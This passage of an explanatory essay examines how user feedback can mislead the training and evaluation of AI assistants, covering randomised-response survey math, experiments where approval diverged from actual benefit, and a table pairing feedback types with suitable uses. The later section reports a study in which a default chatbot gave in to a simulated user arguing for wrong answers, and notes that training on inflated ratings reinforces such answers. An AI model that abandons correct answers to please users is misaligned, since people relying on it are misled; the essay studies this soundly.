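Suppose each employee has a 75% chance (p) of getting the critical statement and a 25% chance of getting its opposite, and 400 of 1,000 employees say yes. Then the share of critics (π) is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50, or 30%. A yes from any one person proves little, because about 225 of the 400 are critics and the other 175 are satisfied employees who got the opposite statement.

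The protection costs precision. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) gives the variance of the estimate, which is equivalent to

P(yes) × (1 − P(yes)) / [n × (2p − 1)²]

where n is the number of respondents. In the example, the margin of error is 6.1 percentage points either way, compared with 2.8 for honest answers to a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 4.6 times as many people. If p were 60%, a yes would mean only a 39% chance that the person was a critic, but the employer would need about 30 times as many people.

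Holbrook and Krosnick's respondents struggled with such a procedure, but Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019) argue in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* that computers could make it more practical. For example, software could reverse an honest click with a probability of 25% before sending it. The user would not need to understand the procedure but would have to trust the software. Google has used a related tool in its Chrome browser to detect security problems, according to *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018).

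In randomised response, software reverses some clicks at random, but the clicks could still help train a reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for wrong labels requires a known error rate that is the same for every label, and the developer can meet this requirement by setting the rate. But randomised response protects only individuals, so it doesn't remove the motive to give false praise to protect a colleague's tool.

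### When free approval differs from benefit

Even without any pressure, approval would not measure how much an answer helps. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, a random half used a version that asked them to specify their message, reader and aims, and to plan the task, before it wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window.

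Essays written with the planning questions scored 0.09 points higher on an AI grader's scale of 1 to 4, a modest gain of 0.29 standard deviations. The grader agreed only moderately with human raters, but people who rated 107 of the essays also gave the planning group higher scores. The planning group nevertheless rated its assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Everyone used the ordinary version of the assistant for the second brief, and people who had earlier answered the planning questions still wrote slightly better essays.

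A developer who trained on the helpfulness ratings would probably remove the planning questions. The ratings may have been reasonable, because the first brief took 28 minutes with the questions and 16 without, and someone might prefer a slightly worse essay to 12 more minutes of work. But each person used only one version for that brief, so nobody could see how much the questions had improved the essay. They would not have learned this from an easy skip or a promise of confidentiality. The developer has to measure the benefit separately, for example by having someone grade the essays without knowing which assistant the writer used.

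In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar mismatch between accuracy and approval. They instructed one version of a chatbot to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user argued for wrong answers, this version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the same chatbot without special instructions. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions, the accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails with the chatbot's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

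The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. Either way, a developer who chose a version by its ratings would have rejected the one that best resisted pressure to change a correct answer.

### Matching feedback to its use

Feedback needs to be most reliable when it is used directly as a reward, because training reinforces the answers with the most inflated scores. Evaluation can tolerate a bias that affects every version equally. Finding faults requires only some genuine complaints that staff can check, so even a very unrepresentative source can be useful. A complaint is especially credible when the person who makes it has something to lose by complaining.

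In the table, E marks a grade that rests mainly on randomised experiments, most of which used surveys or reviews rather than chatbots. J marks a judgement, including inferences from before-and-after comparisons. The suitable uses are all judgements.

| Kind of feedback | Selection error | Reporting error | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered thumbs or hearts | High (E) | Low (J) | Fault-finding |
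| Random sample, asked once, easy to skip | Moderate (E) | Low (J) | Evaluation only |
| Random sample, asked once users know the outcome | Moderate (J) | Low (J) | Direct reward, alongside other checks |
| Confidential rating on a separate page | Moderate (J) | Low (E) | Evaluation only |
| Randomised response | Moderate (J) | Low if users trust and follow it (J) | Evaluation only |
| Rating that users can't skip | Low to moderate (E) | Moderate (E) | Evaluation only, with a comparison group that can skip |
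| Rating required for access | Low if the reward is valuable (J) | High (J) | Fault-finding |
| Choice between two answers with no tie option | Moderate (J) | Moderate (J) | Evaluation only, with the order randomised |
| Rating with a social or job cost | Moderate (J) | High for praise, low for criticism (J) | Fault-finding |
| Paid raters on facts, with golden questions | Low, since the facts are the same for everyone (J) | Low (J) | Direct reward |
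| Paid raters on taste | High, since raters may differ from users (J) | Moderate to high (J) | Evaluation only |
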